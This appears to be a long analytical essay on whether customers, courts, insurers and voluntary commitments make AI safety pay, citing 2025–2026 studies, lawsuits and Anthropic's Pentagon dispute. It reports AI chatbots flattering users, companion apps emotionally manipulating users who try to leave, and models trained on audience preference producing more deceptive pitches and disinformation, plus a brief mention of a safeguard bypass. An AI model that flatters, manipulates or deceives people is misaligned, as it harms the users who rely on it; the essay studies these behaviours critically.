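AI models aren't yet a good substitute for human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven models play the same game. The models often behaved quite differently from one another, and a model could recall the rules well but track the state of the race poorly.

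### When do profit and safety agree?

Profit and safety align most easily when an accident hurts a paying customer who notices the harm and can switch providers. Even then, a provider will do too little to prevent accidents if most of the benefit goes to its customers.

When outsiders suffer the harm, safety work is profitable only if the company expects to pay a large enough share of their losses. In the example at the start of this section, safety work that causes no delay becomes profitable once the company bears 15% of those losses. With the $20 million delay, it has to bear about 32%. If courts rarely enforce the law, the share the company expects to pay is close to zero.

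The cost of delay depends on competitors. If most of the $20 million is sales that the company would lose to a faster rival, a rule that delays every company equally removes most of that cost. But the rule must cover all the serious competitors, and each must be able to check that the others are obeying it.

Catastrophes are the hardest case because no company could pay for the damage. Companies still have a selfish reason to avoid destroying themselves, and in Gan's model that reason alone makes them prefer 69 months to 18 if a common rule can bind them all. But that rule is based only on what the companies themselves stand to lose. A government that also counted everyone else's losses would probably want them to go even slower, unless it thought the public would gain a great deal from having the technology sooner.

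## Do customers, courts and insurers make safety pay?

In the economic models, customers push a company towards safety when they notice a harm and can switch to another company. But real customers sometimes enjoy the product that harms them. Courts can make a company pay for harm its customers overlook, and insurers can charge careless companies more, but both need to know who caused which harm.

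### People like being flattered

The market should correct sycophancy easily, because a chatbot misleads the same person it flatters. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice.

The researchers first gave 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, more than 11,000 questions and statements about personal situations. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

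Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot set up either to endorse their behaviour or to disapprove of it. Those it endorsed rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined being in a quarrel and read a single reply. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

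Even so, participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use that model again. They often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". They thought they were getting honest advice, so they weren't knowingly giving it up for comfort.

The experiments compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so some participants may simply have disliked being told off. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. All the participants lived in the United States, and after one conversation they reported what they intended to do. Someone who loses a friend after months of bad advice might well give up the chatbot, but only if they realise the advice was to blame.

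### The update that users preferred

OpenAI had already run into this problem in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

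OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about what went wrong. The company had made several changes to the model's training, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's researchers were studying problems related to sycophancy, but its release process didn't test for it. The company released the update because it gave more weight to the good test results than to a few testers'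 concerns.

OpenAI reversed itself within days, without a court order, and promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block future launches even when the A/B tests looked good. This gives the product-quality view some support. But this flattery was crude enough for OpenAI to spot over a weekend. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested were already on the market, and a company that relied on ratings from people like their participants would have kept the flattery.

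### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

Companion apps sell conversation with an artificial friend or partner. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what six popular apps do when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations with each app, they had a language model play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply.

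Five of the apps used emotional manipulation in an average of 37% of their replies. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at a secret. A few described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, never did any of this. Its owner, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation.

To see whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion they had built and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. After "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" they stayed for 42 seconds. The most effective reply was a teaser, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept them for 98 seconds. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, and enjoyment had no measurable effect. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued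 after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

Another experiment tested whether customers would punish the company. The researchers showed each of 1,137 people one farewell from a fictional app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The neutral farewell scored 46, the needy plea 70, and a message in which the companion grabs the user's arm 74. The teaser scored 43, not statistically different from the neutral farewell, even though people recognised it as more manipulative.

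So the tactic that kept people longest also did the company no harm. If real customers behave this way, competition will drive out the clingiest companion apps and leave those that manipulate people more subtly. But people who read one message about an imaginary app may be more forgiving than people who have met the same trick ten times.

### What the company charges for

De Freitas and colleagues point out that companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and benefit when users stay longer. The three apps that showed ads used manipulation in 43% of farewells, compared with 29% for the two that sold paid extras without ads. But Chai, one of the three with ads, had the lowest rate of the five, at 13.5%, so the results don't show that advertising in particular is the cause.

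Advertising gives a company another reason to keep people talking. Suppose an extra hour of chat costs the company 10 cents in computing power. If the user pays a fixed monthly subscription, the company loses 10 cents. If it can also show 30 cents' worth of ads in that hour, it gains 20 cents. Without ads, a subscription business would therefore rather have a user who renews every month and asks little. It still has a motive to flatter users, because people renew what they like, but it has a reason to prolong chats only if long chats become a habit that keeps people paying.

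Businesses often pay for a model by the amount of text it processes, so a model that needs three attempts to fix a program brings in about three times as much as one that succeeds at once. The customer gets an itemised bill and can compare it with a rival provider's, which weakens any incentive to sell bad models. Usage fees work well for waste and errors that the customer can count. They don't protect people outside the deal, because a fraudster who uses a model to write convincing scam emails pays the same rate as everyone else.

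### Training a model to win customers

The companies that buy AI also compete with one another, and they may train a model to help them do it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried this with two small models that anyone can download, Qwen from Alibaba and Llama from Meta. (The title alludes to an essay by Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.)

For sales, the training worked like this:

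1. The model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote competing sales pitches.
2. Twenty simulated customers read two pitches and chose one. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played all of them, using a different personal history for each.
3. The model trained on the pitch that most customers had preferred. In a second version of the method, it also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

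El and Zou did the same with election candidates' biographies and simulated voters, and with news articles and simulated social media users. They instructed the models to stay truthful. After training, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, while GPT-4o checked the messages for deception and other harms.

With the second version of the method, the trained model won 55.9% of the contests, 5.9 points more than the 50% that would be a tie.

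| Goal | Model | Gain (points) | Harmful messages before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Votes | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation: 5.7% → 7.2%; populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Votes | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4%; populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Attention | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8%; encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.6% → 1.9% |
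| Attention | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5%; encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.0% → 1.4% |

The models trained on whatever the audience preferred. Nobody rewarded them for lying, but harmful messages became more common in nine of the ten comparisons. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

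The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training runs. In the run with the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose only 5.7%. The 14% rise was also tiny, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27, and counts for the untrained model alone ranged from 18 to 26 across repeated checks. The evidence of a trade-off is much stronger for Qwen on social media, where posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49.

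A simulated customer is also easier to fool than a real one because it sees only the pitch. A real customer who receives a case that isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented facts. When they described the simulated people by traits such as age and income instead of by life history, misleading pitches and populism still increased. But election disinformation didn't increase on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

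In one check, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This shows that the sales skill carries over from simulated customers to real ones. The check didn't test how people would react if they found out that a claim was false.

El and Zou also tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's paid service. The system rejected the election task on safety grounds, but they found no similar restriction on training a model for sales or social media. A developer can evidently refuse this kind of business, at least when the harm is well known and the lost sales are probably small.

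### What business buyers can see

A large company can judge AI better than a lonely person can, because it can test several models on its own work before buying and keeps records of what goes wrong. It will look for leaks, invented facts and deleted files because they harm the company itself.

A business that buys a model has less reason to look for harm to other people. A shop using a trained sales model profits from the model's claim that a case is silicone until customers start returning the case, so at first the shop will think it has bought a good model.

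A choice experiment is a better way to find out what buyers would pay for safety than asking whether it matters to them, because they can say yes without giving anything up. In the experiment, buyers choose between pairs of models that differ in price, accuracy and safety record, and their choices show how much accuracy or money they would give up for a better safety record. Actual purchases are even better evidence. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, reported in mid-2025 that only 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed their AI supplier in the past year, while most had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so it has an interest in how the market looks, but if the figure is roughly right, buyers' threat to switch is weaker than it sounds.

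Business customers respond to some risks. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Any purchasing department can read about a supplier's legal trouble, but finding out whether a model conceals its aims is much harder.

George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market is economists' standard explanation of what happens when buyers can't see quality. Suppose thorough safety testing adds $2 to a supplier's cost for each job and is worth $5 to the customer, and half of all suppliers do it. A customer who can't tell which suppliers test will pay at most $2.50 extra to any of them. After paying for testing, a careful supplier keeps 50 cents of this, while a careless one keeps all $2.50. Careful suppliers therefore have a reason to stop testing, and as they do, customers become willing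 to pay even less. Testing can eventually disappear, even though every customer would have paid enough to cover its cost if they could tell who did it.

An outside evaluator that customers trust could prevent this by telling them which suppliers test properly. But it could only help with the risks that customers care about, and it would have to be independent of the companies it rates.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

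Courts can impose costs that customers don't. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), Republicans hold the attorney general's office in seven of them (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia), and the eighth is Arizona. Florida had sued in June, and there are dozens of private suits.

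The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. If they are right, the agreeableness that participants in Cheng and colleagues' study liked is the product's defect. The states also say OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests its models, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also blame OpenAI for agents that broke into other companies' systems, and Idaho mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in its suit.

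No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, so the suits may describe a product that has since changed. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, said in October that some of those protections don't work as intended.

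The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The safeguards could matter more, because a company can pay a fine without changing its product.

### What Meta agreed to pay

In August 2026 Meta agreed to a proposed settlement of states' claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children and teenagers. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) puts the maximum at $17.1 billion, for 47 states, the District of Columbia and some US territories. The case was about social media, although people sometimes cite it as one about AI chatbots.

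*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) compares the settlement with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that Meta will pay over ten years, which would be about $1.7 billion a year, or less than 1% of that revenue. If the disputed features earned Meta more than the settlement cost, the payment alone didn't make them unprofitable. But Meta also agreed to limit the time children can spend on its platforms each day, stop sending them notifications during school hours and check users' ages more strictly. These terms reduce the platform use that Meta sells to advertisers.

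The settlement also came late. Newspapers reported on the problem in 2021, and the states sued in 2023. An AI company can release several generations of models in five years, and the managers who chose a harmful design may have left by the time anyone pays for it.

Meta and OpenAI both want their rivals to face the same rules. The settlement ties Meta's reforms to similar action by TikTok and YouTube, according to another version of the Associated Press story (2026). OpenAI told the states that it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This may be a delaying tactic, but it also makes economic sense, because Instagram loses much more from a time limit if teenagers can move to TikTok when they reach it.

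### Why insurers are wary

Insurance could turn the risk of a future lawsuit into a yearly cost. Factories with sprinklers pay less for fire insurance, and an insurer could charge less to an AI company that tests its models well. For this to work, the insurer must be able to tell good testing from bad. If it charges everyone the same, insurance weakens the incentive to be safe, because a careless company no longer pays for its own accidents.

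Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. Verisk, a firm that drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced wordings in January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI, intended for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

An exclusion leaves the risk with the business that uses the AI. That business may then choose its supplier more carefully, or ask the supplier to promise compensation in the contract. It may also carry on uninsured, and then it might not have the money to compensate the people it harms.

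Insurers have a particular difficulty with AI because many customers use the same model. Imagine 10,000 firms that each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, about 100 firms will make a claim each year, and the number will rarely exceed 130. An insurer can charge each firm a little over $10,000 and be fairly sure of covering the claims. Now suppose all the firms use one model, and the only danger is a flaw that would hit them all at once. The average loss is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, which few insurers could survive.

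In the extreme case, Anthropic has warned, the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. A government could act as the insurer of last resort, as the US government does for terrorism. But unless it charged for the risk, the government would be subsidising it.

### Which harms escape

Liability works best when one person suffers a serious injury, can show what caused it, and sues a company that can afford to pay. Chatbots often leave a written record of what they told the victim, so a family that sues over a suicide may have the whole conversation. That is much better evidence than most people have against a polluter.

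Small harms spread over many people rarely lead to lawsuits. If someone talks to a flattering chatbot and then doesn't apologise to a friend, nobody will sue. The Meta case shows that states can sometimes combine such harms and sue on everyone's behalf, but they still need a recognisable injury, such as addiction, and years of investigation.

Other harms put little pressure on AI companies because the victims can't trace them. A borrower whom a bank's model wrongly rejects may not know that a model was involved, and a company whose systems are hacked may never learn which model the attacker used. A register of 103 AI risks that Chakravorti compiled with the charity Oxfam also includes cases in which the cause is known but the loss is hard to price. In one, a doctor in Poland lost some of his skill after relying on an algorithm. This may harm his future patients, who would struggle to prove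 it. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention this kind of skill loss.

No company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so the threat of liability can't fully deter one. Some legal scholars have proposed making companies pay punitive damages for near misses, when they still have the money. A judge would then have to estimate how much worse the incident might have been, and experts disagree about that.

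Liability can also discourage companies from finding out about dangers. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation", Chakravorti reports. A company that studies how its model manipulates people and records the results creates evidence for future plaintiffs, while one that never looked can say it didn't know. Courts can reduce this advantage by treating a failure to test as negligence in itself, and legislators can require the tests and protect companies that report the results promptly.

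## What have companies done when safety was costly?

An AI company can choose to pay for safety even when no customer, court or insurer requires it to. What happened when a commitment threatened to cost a company money or put it behind competitors is a better guide to how much it would pay than its statements are.

### Google's ban on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, but also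 that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so it's unclear how much revenue the principles cost it.

Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but doesn't rule out weapons or surveillance. In July Google won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and in December its Gemini models were the first on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff.

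Google may not have had to drop the ban to get the money. Anthropic won an agreement of the same size that July, even though its terms still prohibited two military uses of its models. A company could refuse some military work in 2025 and still be paid for the rest, though Google's ban was broader and might have caused more trouble.

### OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's framework already had a similar exception.

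A reasonable argument for this is that OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to help a criminal who can already get the same help from a rival's model, and its filters may annoy honest customers and drive them away.

But every other company can make the same argument. Suppose three companies have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and one cuts its score to 3. The other two could drop to 4 and still claim to be more careful than the first. If the first company then restored its safeguards, the criminal could still try the other two companies' weakened models. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the conditions were met, probably while losing customers to the rival.

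### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first well-known safety framework. In it, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. Keeping this promise could have been extremely expensive, because rivals would have kept improving their models while Anthropic waited, and its customers and investors could have moved to those rivals.

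On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a looser one. Time magazine reported that the company would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that there was a significant risk of catastrophe. The old rule depended only on whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough for its models. Now Anthropic has no clear duty to stop if it is in second place, even if its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals.

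Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while competitors raced ahead. That claim is too strong, at least in Gan's model, where a company that slows down alone still makes a catastrophe less likely, although it loses a lot by doing so and its rivals share the benefit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doesn't think the danger is small. According to Nolan, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

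In Anthropic's defence, a company that knows it won't keep a promise should say so, and Anthropic did so publicly. But the promise was meant to bind the company when stopping became expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that became more likely.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

On the day Anthropic published the looser policy, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, to discuss two limits the company did keep.

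American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see or stop what the Pentagon did with Claude. The Pentagon still gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

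In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is close to saying that the product wasn't ready. He also argued that existing law wasn't designed for the surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic added that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

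At the meeting, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" but said he had many other suppliers, none of whom had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, labeling it a supply chain risk and cutting it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

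Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In a memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

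Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon, had emailed Amodei about a possible contract to say, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She found that the government's only justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin struck down one designation. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*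 (2026).

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could deny the military something it needs, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The judges also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety.

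Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about sabotage and deception, and didn't cover a supplier that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings differ greatly on what a company can lose by refusing the Pentagon. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes, so in her view a company that refuses should lose only the contract. In the appeals court's view, the Pentagon can also bar its contractors from using the company's model in their work on Pentagon systems. Every developer shapes its models through training, so the appeals court's reasoning could apply to any developer that sets limits on military use.

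On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's summary of the litigation, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse's reason was that the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

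### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so losing the agreement made little financial difference.

Losing other customers could have mattered much more. More than 100 businesses told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

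Anthropic told Lin's court that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. This forecast assumed that all the government's measures would stand, but Lin had suspended the ones before her in March. Defense News reports a stronger claim by Anthropic, that the designation has already cost it billions. Anthropic has an incentive to estimate its losses generously because it is suing over them. The appeals judges, who refused in April to suspend the other designation, described the financial risk as "relatively contained".

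The refusal also won Anthropic some customers. Claude's phone app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend. Most people who download the app use it for free, so its rank doesn't measure how much of the lost business the new users replaced. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that the refusal impressed people the company would like to hire. Judging by the record IPO in November, the refusal didn't scare investors away either.

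None of this was certain in February. Anthropic's sales were then running at about $14 billion a year, so losing several billion would have seriously hurt the company. It had also heard Hegseth's threat before it refused. Its refusal is the best evidence so far that a frontier company will sometimes risk a lot of money for a principle.

Anthropic's refusal may not have protected anyone. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and if one of them provides what Anthropic wouldn't, Americans are no safer from surveillance.

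### Models that companies held back

On 7 April 2026, with both lawsuits under way, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. The model was exceptionally good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool, and promised them up to $100 million worth of free use. A model of the same class first became available to the public on 9 June.

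Masnick (2026), a technology writer, thinks this was probably somewhere between caution and advertising. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. So the danger was real, though Anthropic may have oversold part of it.

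Holding Mythos back also helped Anthropic politically. The company briefed senior officials before the release, and ten days after it, Amodei and the White House discussed working together. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos less than two months after Trump told every agency to drop Anthropic.

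The public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that passed suspicious requests to a weaker model. Three days after releasing it, Anthropic shut off access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted organisations, because the government had imposed export controls on them. According to Masnick, the trigger was a way of getting around the safeguards, which Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had reported to the government. Fortune reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the controls.

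A weakness in the safeguards took a new product off the market within days, which seems to support the product-quality view, but Anthropic's conflict with the government may also have contributed. The company was already fighting the government in court, and Hegseth publicly celebrated having thrown it out of the Pentagon. A company on better terms with the government might have got a phone call and a week to fix the problem. Anthropic eventually resumed selling such models and released Fable 5.2 to the public in November.

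OpenAI has also delayed a model, at a much lower cost. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, saying it needed more safety tests because OpenAI couldn't take it back once it was released. OpenAI's researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the "high" level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after Altman announced the delay. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have been ready sooner without the extra tests.

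### Attempts to slow down together

Companies that say they can't stop alone could try to stop together. Amodei called for a slower pace in his 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic still won't slow down alone, but according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do.

In September Mills reported that Trump had ruled out slowing AI down and had written, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" On 29 September Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to four layers of safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and, as Gan points out, doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

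Audits were easier to agree on than speed, which isn't surprising because an audit burdens every signatory without deciding which company wins. It could still be useful if it catches a dangerous model before release, or if a bad result becomes public and embarrasses the company. Mills describes two practical obstacles: models now reveal less about how they reach their answers, and companies run thousands of partly autonomous agents at once, which makes checking them in real time extremely difficult.

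Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so stricter terms would still not have applied to some of the main competitors.

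Three weeks later, OpenAI's leaders Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits could change over time. The proposal is surprising from Brockman, who had spent the year funding a campaign for light regulation, although companies could agree on limits voluntarily while regulation stayed light.

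Any such limit needs a measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that could come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the words that really did come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

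A model that always gives the right word a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to 20%, its perplexity falls to 5. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) Lower perplexity means better predictions, so an agreement could forbid companies from going below a set perplexity without extra safeguards.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the problem with others, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score. This can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it much better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the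 limit and still build a more dangerous system.

Kaplan's objections are serious, because companies will stop only if they can tell whether their rivals have stopped too. *Racing to Ruin* showed the same thing, and a bad measure could lead everyone to believe in a pause that wasn't happening. Another obstacle is that rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law. Still, two companies competing for the same customers were now arguing in public about how to measure a limit, which is a more practical question than whether to have one, though neither has promised to stop at any particular number.

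### Which commitments survived?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all cited competition between countries or companies when they loosened their commitments. The economic models of races predict that companies that sincerely care about safety will respond to competition this way. But a company that didn't care would also blame competition, because it is a convenient excuse. A better test of sincerity is whether companies support strict rules that also bind their rivals. The accord and the Paris Call suggest that they will readily sign weak ones.

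The limits Anthropic refused to drop for the Pentagon were narrow and easy to understand, and its staff and the public would have known immediately if it had given in. A promise to pause when safeguards are inadequate is vaguer, because the company decides what counts as adequate, and keeping it could mean losing the race altogether. Restricting releases was less of a sacrifice because the restrictions lasted weeks or months. Judging from these few cases, companies seem more willing to give up a particular sale or wait a little than to fall behind their competitors for good.

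A handful of well-known cases can't establish a general rule. Suppose AI companies made 100 costly safety promises and kept 90. If journalists covered eight of the ten broken promises and only four of the 90 kept, readers would think that companies break two-thirds of their promises. Coverage could also make companies look better than they are, because a company can quietly cancel a safety test that outsiders never knew about and publicize its decision to withhold a model for safety reasons.

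The cases aren't independent, either. Most of those in which safety hurt a company's business involve Anthropic, which may be unusual, and the Pentagon dispute affected how the government treated Anthropic's later models. A fairer study would list every commitment in every company's safety framework on a given date, predict which ones would hurt the company's business, and check a few years later what had happened to each.

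## How many people do this work inside AI companies, and can they stop a release?

A safety commitment does little unless someone inside the company checks whether it applies and can make executives act on the answer. In her March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, though she called the estimate rough.

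Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column. That is 3.4% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI had about 200 of the 373 and xAI two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

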